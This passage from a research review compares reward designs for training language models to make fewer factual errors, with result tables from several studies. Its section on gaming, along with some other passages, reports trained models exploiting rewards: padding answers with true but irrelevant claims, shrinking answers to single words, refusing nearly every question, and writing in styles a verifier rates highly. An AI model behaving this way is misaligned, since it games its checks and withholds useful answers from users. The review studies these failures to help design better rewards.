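| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 63.4 | 81.3 | 46.7 | 73.1% |
| | Whole answer | 63.9 | 81.9 | 49.3 | 65.4% |
| | Sentence | 63.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 63.7% |
| | Statement | 65.1 | 83.0 | 52.3 | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 65.3 | 77.7 | 48.7 | 84.1% |
| | Whole answer | 66.8 | 75.8 | 51.6 | 87.9% |
| | Sentence | 69.8 | 78.9 | 52.0 | 92.3% |
| | Statement | 71.4 | 78.6 | 55.8 | 79.1% |

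Statement credit beat whole-answer credit in all six comparisons, four of them out of domain. This is unusually direct evidence that finer credit can help on unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't show that a larger share of the in-domain gain carries over. On biographies, Llama's ratio of out-of-domain to in-domain gain was 1.16 with statement credit and 1.93 with whole-answer credit, though the whole-answer ratio is based on an in-domain gain of only 1.5 points. On SQuADv2, the ratios were 0.15 and −1.27, respectively.

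Some of statement credit's advantage may come from abstention, because the models trained with it answered the fewest biography questions (last column). FActScore counts only answered questions, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. If unanswered questions counted as zero, whole-answer credit would beat statement credit for both models, by 32.2 to 31.0 for Qwen and 45.4 to 44.1 for Llama. That rule is harsh, though, since declining is often the right choice.

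Qwen's average over the three tests also depended on which model checked the answers, ranging from 64.3 to 66.8 with statement credit. Switching from whole-answer to statement credit raised the average from 65.1 to 66.8. Because each model also checked its own answers, the models' verdicts could diverge during training.

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) added sentence-level credit to GRPO. They focused on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering and usually earn a reward only for the final answer. Learning from such rewards is very noisy when successes are rare. If the chance of success is $p$, the standard deviation of a simple estimate of the update is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times its average. That ratio is about 2.7 for the 12 per cent case above and 35 for the case under 0.1 per cent.

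FSPO checks each sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence and scores it 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. It adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer. GRPO then computes an advantage for the whole response, and FSPO reverses the sign of that advantage for supported sentences in a below-average response and for contradicted sentences in an above-average one.

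This corrects the direction of the update, but its size still depends on the response as a whole. If the four biographies above were reasoning texts with equally good final answers, true sentences would receive an advantage of +1.60 in the worst one and +1.07 in the flawless one. The response with eight true claims would have an advantage of zero, so the update would not correct its two errors.

Even so, FSPO worked well in the reported tests. Li and Ng trained on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that each combine several facts. The pre-trained Qwen2.5-7B improved from 48.0 to 83.0 per cent on a test of choosing the correct answer from two, and from 38.2 to 58.4 per cent on TruthfulQA. FSPO also beat a version of GRPO that added the averaged sentence scores to the reward without changing the advantage of individual sentences. Assigning credit to individual sentences therefore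 helped even when both methods used the same kind of verdicts, but the factual test in that comparison required the model to choose an answer, not write a long one.

### Rewarding the share of supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept a single reward for the whole answer and focused on how to calculate it. Their reward, introduced earlier, is the share of supported claims plus bonuses for detail and for beating the starting model's answer. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds.

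They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate its own most accurate answers to about 3,000 synthetic questions, then used another 4,000 for GRPO or DPO. The table averages results over six sets of long-answer questions. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Training after imitation | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
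| Starting model, no training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by precision | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| GRPO, precision and answer comparison | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| GRPO, all three terms | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |

The researchers chose the fifth row, which doesn't use the detail bonus, as their main model. Without the answer comparison, the model raised its score partly by making true claims that were less relevant to the question. The third row gives the fairest comparison with DPO because both methods rewarded precision alone. In that comparison, online training was 2 points ahead on precision and 6 on win rate. Most of the main model's 17-point lead in win rate came from adding the answer comparison to the reward.

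Precision rose by 19 to 33 points on all six test sets. The gain was smallest on LongFact, whose questions were used as examples for writing the training questions, so the improvement was not limited to prompts similar to the training questions. But all six sets ask for long answers, so transfer to other formats remains untested.

This version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the spread. The four biographies would receive advantages of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.3. Skipping the division keeps advantages small when rewards differ only slightly, whereas standard GRPO can turn a difference of one claim, perhaps caused by one mistaken verdict, into an advantage as large as a difference of many claims would produce.

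A reward can also encourage completeness by checking an answer against a list of facts it should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built this list for each training question from facts the starting model could already state. They had the model write eight answers, used a checker to compare the claims with Wikipedia, and kept the supported claims, leaving out duplicates and minor facts.

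During training, each answer gets a recall score, the share of checklist facts it states correctly, and a precision score, the share of the facts it attempts that are correct. If a checklist has ten facts and an answer gets six right, gets one wrong and omits three, recall is 0.6 and precision is 0.86. A small network, trained on the checked claims, also estimates how likely all the answer's claims are to be true. This avoided web searches during training and cut the time for computing rewards from 1,056 to 127 seconds per step, after about 20 hours of preparation.

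The method raised the biography precision of the pre-trained Qwen2.5-14B from 46.8 to 61.2 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for GRPO with FActScore as the only factual reward. On LongWiki, a set of long questions based on Wikipedia, the method raised precision from 43.5 to 55.2 per cent and recall from 66.1 to 68.1, whereas the FActScore reward raised precision to 47.3 but lowered recall to 53.2. With the truth estimate as the only factual reward, precision reached 72.4 per cent and recall fell to 36.9.

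Some training questions imitated those in LongWiki and LongFact, but none of the three training sources consisted of biographies, so the biography gain is evidence of transfer. But Li and colleagues rewarded only whole answers and did not test whether rewarding each checked claim separately would have worked better.

### An all-or-nothing fact check

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared partial and all-or-nothing rewards on the same training questions. They used real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, whose answers contained checkable facts. They trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), the all-or-nothing contradiction check described earlier.

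The comparisons included GRPO with two other rewards: the share of claims that VeriScore marked as supported, and a language model's rating of general quality. For the offline baselines, the researchers sampled eight answers per question and scored them with VeriScore. They trained one model to imitate the best answer and another with DPO on the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided that the two answers differed in length by less than 10 per cent.

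The table's first two columns show the percentage of false or unsupported claims in long answers. The next two show the percentage of short questions the model answered wrongly when it could say "I don't know". PopQA has factual questions about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general requests.

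| Model and training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitation | 75.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, general quality | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
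| GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 50.5 | 82.2 | 55.1 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Imitation | 78.9 | 48.7 | 83.8 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 73.4 | 43.9 | 82.6 | 54.5 | 39.6 | 58.1 |
| GRPO, general quality | 82.6 | 53.7 | 80.4 | 54.0 | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 61.1 | 32.6 | 73.0 | 51.3 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 46.5 | 28.9 | 46.6 | 37.3 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

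Binary RAR had the lowest error rate on every factual test for both models. Its lead over VeriScore on long answers was large for the 4B model, but for the 8B model it was only 0.3 points on WildHallucinations, a test with questions about a wide range of things and people. The general-quality reward made long answers less accurate in all four cases. All three rewards applied to whole answers, so it matters what a response-level reward is based on.

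Binary RAR's better result on long answers carries more weight because the researchers scored accuracy by extracting claims and looking for support. That method is much closer to the VeriScore reward than to a contradiction check.

Binary RAR also avoided most of the loss in general quality seen with VeriScore. The 8B model's AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points with VeriScore and 0.8 points with Binary RAR. On the other general tests, including reasoning and programming, most changes were small.

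The biographies became shorter without losing much correct information. The 8B model's average fell from 30.0 claims per biography to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so each biography had about 16 fewer incorrect claims on average. The model had evidently learned to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong, which seemed to be the general habit most likely to transfer.

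On short questions, the improvement came from abstention. After training, the 8B model declined 55.2 per cent of PopQA questions and 27.5 per cent of GPQA questions. The share of all PopQA questions it answered correctly fell by about 2 points, while the share it answered wrongly fell by 44. When the researchers required an answer, accuracy was almost unchanged, at 20.6 per cent on PopQA compared with 20.2 before training, so training had not changed how much the model could recall.

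### Why the all-or-nothing reward may have won

GRPO credited whole answers in every arm, so these results say nothing about finer credit. They do compare units of judgement, but the two factual rewards also differ in other ways:

| | Binary RAR | VeriScore reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of judgement | Whole answer | Claim |
| Combining rule | All or nothing | Share of claims |
| A claim without evidence | No effect | Lowers the score |
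| A reply of "I don't know" | Earns full reward | Contains no claim to support |
| Evidence shown to the verifier | Eight extracts of 512 tokens per answer | Four extracts of 256 tokens per claim |
| Training | About 2,000 steps | 1,000 steps |

An all-or-nothing reward is much less rare if an answer only has to avoid contradicted claims. In Song and colleagues' sample, 55 per cent of claims were supported and 2.8 per cent were contradicted. At those rates, if claims were independent, about 57 per cent of 20-claim answers would contain no contradicted claim, but practically none would have support for every claim. Many ordinary answers therefore earn the full reward under the contradiction rule, which then gives the model no incentive to change them. VeriScore can still reward a more general or more easily documented version.

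Abstention probably explains much of the difference on short questions. Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer, whereas the VeriScore reward has no claims to count in such a response. A fractional reward that gave credit for abstention might have done just as well.

The language model Qwen3-32B did the checking for both rewards. For VeriScore, it extracted claims and then judged each one, while for Binary RAR it read the answer and the evidence once. Either task could produce more mistakes than the other, depending on the length of the answer.

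Training time also differed because the researchers stopped the VeriScore run early to protect general performance. Their stated limit was a 10 per cent drop on any general test, yet the reported 8B model had lost 23 per cent of its AlpacaEval score. More training might have improved its accuracy further, but would probably have reduced its quality more. This reward also lacked the answer comparison that had prevented a similar loss in the work of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, so its poor AlpacaEval score does not show how every claim-fraction reward would perform.

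Three further variants separate some of these factors. The first turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward, with a pass if at least half the claims were supported, but answer quality still fell. The second rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, and the model produced accurate but less relevant statements. In the third, the whole-answer verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10, which the model raised by writing in styles that the verifier rated highly. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the method needs both a judgement of the whole answer and an all-or-nothing score.

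The variants provide stronger evidence for all-or-nothing scoring than for judging the answer as a whole. None of them tests a claim checker that gives a reward of 1 only if it finds no contradicted claim. That test would keep Binary RAR's scoring rule and change only whether the verifier checks individual claims or the whole answer.

The drift penalty also had to be strong enough. In one trial with $\beta$ at 0.001, the model produced short, uninformative answers that earned the reward but lost on AlpacaEval. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.001 for the 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B model, so the safe value presumably depends on the model.

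The experiment provides less evidence about retained gain. Biographies and short questions differ from many WildChat requests, so the lower error rates are evidence of broad improvement. But the researchers did not report accuracy on held-out WildChat requests, so the in-domain gain needed to calculate the ratio is unknown.

### A rerun with almost no difference

*Only Say What You Know* retrained models with both rewards in 2026 and found nearly equal results. The table shows the average VeriScore F1 over five sets of long-answer questions. This F1 combines precision with the number of supported claims.

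| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

Each reward beat the other on two models, by at most 0.7 points. Both helped Llama much more than the Qwen models, so the starting model mattered far more than the choice of reward.

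The original study measured error rate and the rerun measured F1, but this difference doesn't fully explain why their results disagree. In the original study, Qwen3-8B kept its correct biography claims and dropped most of the others. With $K$ at 26, its average claim counts would raise F1 from about 31 to 43. In the rerun, the same model's biography F1 only rose from 39.90 to 40.05. The rerun used a different verifier and may have used different training questions or settings, any of which could have weakened the effect. Whatever the cause, the large gain from Binary RAR does not appear reliably under new conditions.

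The 2026 paper's own method did better than both rewards, raising Qwen3-8B's average to 69.11. It labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable according to the share of supported claims. GPT-5 then revises the final answer to keep what the reliable steps support, and the model learns to imitate both the labels and the revised answer. Judging parts of a response separately can therefore be useful even without reinforcement learning, although researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

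### When successes are too rare to learn from

Training with an all-or-nothing reward requires occasional successes, but they can be very rare. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer single-fact questions without writing out reasoning. A correct answer received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. The researchers removed test questions that asked for facts in the training set.

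GRPO raised accuracy by about 10 points on average across three sets of questions. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent, while DPO raised it only to 30.5. Training on one set also improved accuracy on the others, except in combinations involving the very difficult SimpleQA. These tests changed the topics and style of the questions, but the answers remained short.

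Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each training question before training, to see which questions improved the model most. For about 18 per cent of the questions, none of the 128 answers was correct. Training on these questions alone produced about 83 per cent of the gain from training on the full set.

A model that fails to answer a question correctly in 128 attempts may still be able to do so. If its chance of success on each attempt is 1 per cent, it will fail all 128 times in 28 per cent of cases. A group of eight answers would contain a success about 8 per cent of the time. If only one answer in the group is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, which strongly reinforces it.

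Learning stalled in two situations. Training on SimpleQA, where the models began with 4 to 5 per cent accuracy, raised or lowered their scores by less than a point. Gains were also marginal when the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, because correct answers that were worded differently earned nothing. A strict verifier can therefore leave a model with too few rewarded answers to learn from, as difficult questions do.

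With long answers, a model can get around this shortage in a way it couldn't with these questions. If it can't write twenty correct claims, it can still earn an all-or-nothing reward by writing five, or by abstaining if the reward allows it. This may explain why the two uses of such a reward had different effects. The models recalled more facts when only correct answers earned the reward, but when "I don't know" earned just as much, the model mainly learned when not to answer, and its accuracy when forced to answer barely changed.

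## Five methods retrained and tested on one benchmark

Most of the results so far come from the researchers who designed each method, and each team chose its own model, training questions and checker. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for improving accuracy. They first retrained a model with each method in a setup close to the original, then applied all five methods to the same model and ran the same four tests on the resulting versions.

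Three of the methods are FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO. FactGRPO is the name used in this comparison for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' online reward, which is based on the share of supported claims. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, train on short questions with known answers and also reward abstention.

KnowRL first trains a model to imitate worked examples, then applies GRPO. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. The model also gains or loses 1 for its formatting, and a wrong answer earns partial credit if the written reasoning is factually accurate. Leaving those two parts aside, a model with a chance $p$ of being right can expect

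$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1$$

from answering and 1 from refusing. Refusing therefore pays better unless the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

FAITH samples several answers from the model to each training question and uses their consistency to estimate whether the model has learned the answer. It adds this estimate to the prompt, then trains with PPO and an extra reward between −2 and 2 that depends on the estimate. A final stage corrects answers using retrieved text.

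### Results in the original setups

Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the five methods. FLAME beat ordinary preference training by 2.6 points on biography precision, compared with 5.6 in the original study. But judges preferred its answers only 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 per cent in the original. The researchers had to replace unreleased reward models and a judge that was no longer available, which may explain part of the gap between the studies. In both studies, biography precision fell slightly during FLAME's DPO stage (from 54.6 to 54.2 per cent in the new one). FLAME's advantage came from having higher precision after imitation and losing less of it during DPO.

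The model released by *FactAlign*'s designers did better than the researchers' own version, which was trained without the general preference data and got worse. On 190 LongFact questions, the released model's precision was 73.0 per cent, up from 67.5 for the starting model. The number of claims per answer barely changed, but supported claims rose by 6 per cent and unsupported ones fell by 19 per cent. This is good independent evidence for a method that includes sentence-level credit, although the questions resembled its training data and the method also credits whole answers.

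FactGRPO's precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. The number of supported claims fell, whereas it rose in the original experiment. However, this run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and the average reward barely changed, from 0.704 over the first fifth of the run to 0.718 over the last.

KnowRL's released model answered two of 500 SimpleQA questions correctly, down from nine for the starting model. Its measured accuracy still rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent, similar to the published rise from 1.9 to 4.6, because the measure excludes refusals, which rose from 10 to 93 per cent of questions.

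FAITH's PPO stage added 0.33 points of precision on average, compared with 1.20 in the published version without the retrieval stage. The model almost never refused to answer, although FAITH's own estimates put the share of questions unknown to the model at 17 to 56 per cent, depending on the question set.

### The common benchmark

For the common test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method, adjusting only small adapters (parameters added to the model) and keeping the original parameters fixed. VeriScore checked the long answers, which were biographies and replies to the Alpaca-Fact requests. GPT-4o graded the short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA and 817 TruthfulQA questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. All figures are percentages.

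| Training | Biography precision | Alpaca-Fact precision | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA correct | TruthfulQA declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 61.8 | 3.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 10.8 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 62.1 | 3.2 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 10.8 |
| *FactAlign* | 34.3 | 59.8 | 3.2 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 11.1 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 58.2 | 3.2 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 12.4 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 62.4 | 5.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 36.8 |
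| FAITH | 37.4 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 2.9 |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model. FAITH had the highest biography precision, but its biographies averaged 0.6 claims each. With irrelevant claims filtered out, FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies was 34.2 per cent, compared with 32.5 for the untrained model. This small gain disappeared when the recall setting changed.

FactGRPO also answered slightly more SimpleQA questions correctly, up from 34 to 52, but its wrong answers rose from about 154 to 534 because the model declined to answer far less often.

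On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 points and FAITH about 25. These losses seem to come from the imitation stage rather than the rewards, because both models had already lost that much when it ended, scoring 23.6 and 16.5 per cent. In the methods with an imitation stage, later training changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points and long-answer precision by less than 3. Amatya and colleagues think the imitation stage sets the format and length of answers, so the reward has little left to change.

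### How much a null result can show

The common test used much smaller training budgets than the original papers and only one training run per method. The measurements were also noisy. When a different judge regraded the short answers, up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels changed, but the two large losses remained.

Some of the changes to the methods also altered their main ideas. For example, FLAME's imitation stage used Llama-2-70B's answers to factual questions instead of the model's own, so the result is weak evidence of how well FLAME works as designed.

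There is also little evidence that training raised the rewards. FLAME's reward was higher for the untrained model's answers than for FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward was highest for FactGRPO's answers, but only because every other model failed the reward's format check. If training has not raised a model's reward, the model's test scores cannot show the effect of optimizing that reward.

The test was sensitive enough to detect gains as large as some of the published ones. KnowRL's 7-point drop in biography precision was statistically significant, and a 20-point rise would have been obvious. A developer who trains small adapters for a short time therefore shouldn't expect the published results. Training for longer or training all the parameters could still work, as *FactAlign*'s released model suggests.

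The common test also can't show which kind of reward transfers better. None of its models learned from general preferences alone, and the gains were so small that retaining them is not meaningful evidence of transfer. Online and offline methods performed about equally well, but for the same reasons this is weak evidence that the choice between them doesn't matter.

### Gaming by relevance, brevity, refusal and format

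The study is more informative about how a model could earn these rewards without becoming more accurate. FactGRPO's reward uses VeriScore's verdicts, so it too credits irrelevant claims. When asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the model wrote that it had no information about him and described the Shaolin Temple in China instead. This response received 0.84 for the factual part of the reward and zero for answer quality, which could add at most 0.1.

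The reward for FactGRPO's biographies rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims they contained. Training would therefore favour such claims, but it isn't clear that the model had learned to add them yet. About 36 per cent of its biographies contained them, which is at the low end of the range for the models that wrote full answers. Filtering them out lowered FactGRPO's precision on biographies by 4 points, compared with 7 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, it lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points and the untrained model's by 13.

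FAITH's answers were too short. Its imitation stage used short reference answers, which cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and PPO did not lengthen it. On Alpaca-Fact, most of its answers contained nothing to check. The table counts these as zero, but excluding them would raise FAITH's precision from 10.1 to 78.1 per cent, well above every other model's.

KnowRL's reward encouraged refusal, as the calculation above predicts. In four of the researchers' training runs, the model ended up refusing 97 to 100 per cent of questions. A fifth run used both the imitation stage and the original paper's lower learning rate, and refusals stayed at 0.2 per cent. The model's average reward in that run was about −0.64, lower than if it had refused every question. GRPO can reinforce only the answers a model samples, so this model probably refused too rarely for training to reinforce refusal.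 Such a reward may look safe in one run but fail at a higher learning rate.

The effects of format are harder to classify as gaming. FactGRPO's reward requires the model to separate its reasoning from its answer with special tags. The trained model did so in 83 per cent of biographies but only 6 per cent of SimpleQA answers. Its SimpleQA answers were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's. KnowRL, which was trained on short questions, had trouble with biographies instead. Its biographies contained more claims than the untrained model's (29.8 against 27.6) but fewer supported ones (11.3 against 12.0).

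A single accuracy score can hide all of these behaviours, but other measurements would reveal them:

| Behaviour | Claims per answer | Abstention rate | Warning sign in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant claims | Steady or rising | Low, because the model keeps writing | Precision falls sharply after relevance filtering |
| One-word answers | Near zero | Near zero | Precision may be high even after filtering, but F1@K collapses |
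| Refusal | Near zero | Rising | Accuracy on attempted questions rises while total correct answers fall |
| Habits from the training format | Too many or too few for the question | May rise or fall | Scores hold up on the training format and drop on others |

These problems may appear only when the question format changes. A one-word answer is ideal for a trivia question, so a trivia test would not reveal FAITH's brevity as a problem. On biographies, its F1@K was under 4 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the untrained model. Irrelevant facts are also easy to miss in open-ended answers, where almost anything on the subject may seem useful. A low retained gain on a new format can therefore mean that the in-domain gain came partly from a shortcut, rather than that a real improvement failed to transfer.

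### Weighting claims by importance

Several teams changed their rewards in 2026 to block these shortcuts. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical assistant whose reward subtracts a penalty for false or unproven claims. If the penalty is the share of such claims in an answer, a model can lower it by adding trivial truths. An answer with two bad claims out of ten has a penalty of 0.2, and adding ten trivial truths cuts it to 0.1. A strict penalty can also make the model write less.

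Their reward merges claims with the same meaning and gives each remaining claim a weight $w_k$:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}-\lambda(R_{\text{task}})\,\frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{bad}}w_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer meets a list of medical criteria. The factor $\lambda$ rises with this score, from almost 0 at 0.75 to 0.5 at 0.85 and almost 1 at 0.95. The model can therefore learn to write useful answers before errors reduce its reward by much.

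If the ten trivial claims had a weight of 0.3 and the others a weight of 1, padding would lower the penalty only to 0.15. But the weight depends on how closely a claim matches some sentence in the answer, not on its importance to the question, so a trivial claim with its own sentence could receive almost full weight. Merging repeated claims is probably a more reliable defence.

With this reward, the share of claims that the evidence contradicted fell from 4.7 to 2.5 per cent, and the share it could not settle fell from 3.6 to 2.1 per cent. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a plain penalty reduced errors about as much but caused a severe drop in the HealthBench score. The researchers introduced the weights and the gradual penalty together, so we can't tell which one prevented the drop. Training and testing both used medical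 questions, so we also don't know whether the results transfer to other subjects.

### Rewarding what an answer should contain

Another approach is to reward completeness directly. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each question a rubric, a list of required and optional points that an answer should cover. Two language models drafted each rubric and a third merged the drafts. An answer gets up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, if it covers all of them, up to 0.2 more for optional points.

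They trained two models on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document to answer from. In the table, "support" is a reward given only if every factual sentence is supported. "Detail" and "comparison" are bonuses like those of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The last two columns are out-of-domain tests. CL-bench scores answers with checklists, and the creative-writing figure is a win rate. All figures except claims are percentages.

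| Model | Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| | Support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| | Support, detail, comparison | 30.8 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| | Support, rubric, comparison | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 |
| | Rubric only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 15.9 | 37.6 |
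| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Untrained | 20.6 | 36.4 | 19.4 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| | Support only | 51.2 | 16.3 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| | Support, detail, comparison | 49.6 | 22.3 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| | Support, rubric, comparison | 38.2 | 46.1 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| | Rubric only | 14.9 | 52.8 | 34.5 | 9.2 | 5.6 |

Rewarding support alone gave the best in-domain accuracy but the worst results on both out-of-domain tests. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers shrank within a few training steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. For both models, only the combination of support, rubric and comparison beat the untrained version on in-domain accuracy and both out-of-domain tests.

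The size of each bonus helps explain this. If an answer already has ten supported sentences, another adds a detail bonus of about 0.009, while an unsupported sentence removes the full support reward of 1. Adding a sentence therefore raises the expected reward only if its chance of being unsupported is below 1 per cent. In the combined reward, support contributes 0.5 and covering one of ten required points adds 0.032, so a sentence that covers such a point raises the expected reward if its chance of being unsupported is below about 6 per cent.

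The out-of-domain tests measure completeness and general quality, so they don't show whether accuracy carried over. CL-bench's checklists also resemble the rubric reward. Most of the in-domain accuracy gains came from tests that supplied a document. When Qwen wrote biographies from memory, fewer than 1 per cent were fully supported, whichever of these rewards it was trained with.

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, a customer-support study with real users, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on 4,270 past conversations about a referral programme. Precision, $p$, was the share of the model's claims that its retrieved evidence supported. Coverage, $c$, was the share of claims in the human operator's reply that the model also made. About a quarter of operators' claims lacked full support in the records available to the model, so the researchers also tried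 counting only the verified ones. The table shows the percentage of text replies with a hallucination or rule violation, of responses that addressed the customer's need, and of cases in which the model replied in text.

| Reward | Flagged replies | Need addressed | Text replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Coverage only, verified claims | 76.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| F1 of precision and coverage, all operator claims | 39.1 | 72.6 | 81.2 |
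| F1 of precision and coverage, verified claims | 32.5 | 68.3 | 81.2 |

Giving more credit for coverage made replies more responsive but less accurate. The researchers eventually replaced F1 with $p(0.3+0.7c)$, which puts more emphasis on precision. Under F1, a reply with $p=0.9$ and $c=0.5$ scores 0.64, slightly below the 0.67 for a complete but half-false reply ($p=0.5$, $c=1$). Under the new formula, the more accurate reply scores higher, at 0.59 against 0.50. With the rest of the reward unchanged, the switch lowered the share of flagged replies from 17.2 to 12.3 per cent and slightly raised the share that addressed the customer's need.

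The final reward also penalized specific mistakes that human reviewers had found, such as confusing the customer who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. The share of flagged replies fell to 8.6 per cent. In a live test against the company's older scripted bot, the share of conversations that closed without a human operator rose from 63.3 to 80.8 per cent. Human reviewers found unsupported claims in 0.6 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 5.0 per cent for a model trained by imitation. The live test compared whole systems, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward.

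An earlier version of the reward gave credit for matching templates of operators' answers. The model trained with it won 74 per cent of the untied offline comparisons with the final model, but in live use it closed only 78.6 per cent of conversations without an operator, against 84.4 per cent for the final model. A reward for helpfulness can therefore also be gamed, even when its judge agrees well with people.

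### Listing errors in image captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tests a similar idea on long image captions. Its comparison isolates the unit of judgement unusually well, because every version used the same training images, starting model and judge, and GRPO always credited the whole caption. The judge either gave the caption a single score from 0 to 10 or listed its differences from a reference caption, checked each against the image and recorded the type and severity of any error. In the second case, the reward depended on the weighted number of errors.

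Single scores quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and left out more of what was in the image. The lists of errors allowed the researchers to choose a balance by changing the weights for minor, moderate and severe errors:

| Severity weights | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
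| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

None of these settings improved both measures at once, so the method does not remove the trade-off. The judge also produced the test scores, although human experts agreed with 87 per cent of its labels in a sample.

The researchers also tested the models on five sets of questions about images, although training had used captions. The average score was 58.2 before training. It rose to 63.5 with a reward that compared the caption's errors with the reference's, and to 61.3 with a single score from a judge that also saw the reference. A reward that counted only the caption's errors reached 60.7, slightly below the single score. Judging claim by claim can therefore help a model on a new format, but the result depends on how the reward combines the verdicts.

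### Penalizing steps that add nothing

Rewarding each correct step gives a model an incentive to write more of them. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, where they trained small reasoning models to answer questions from supplied passages. If the final answer was correct, each reasoning sentence earned 1 if the passage supported it and −1 otherwise. The models began to write accurate sentences that contributed nothing to the answer.

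The repair compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the two mean nearly the same thing, the later sentence's reward drops by 0.2, and the deduction grows by another 0.2 each time the model repeats the point. After five repeats, a supported sentence earns no reward. A separate penalty discourages repeated wording.

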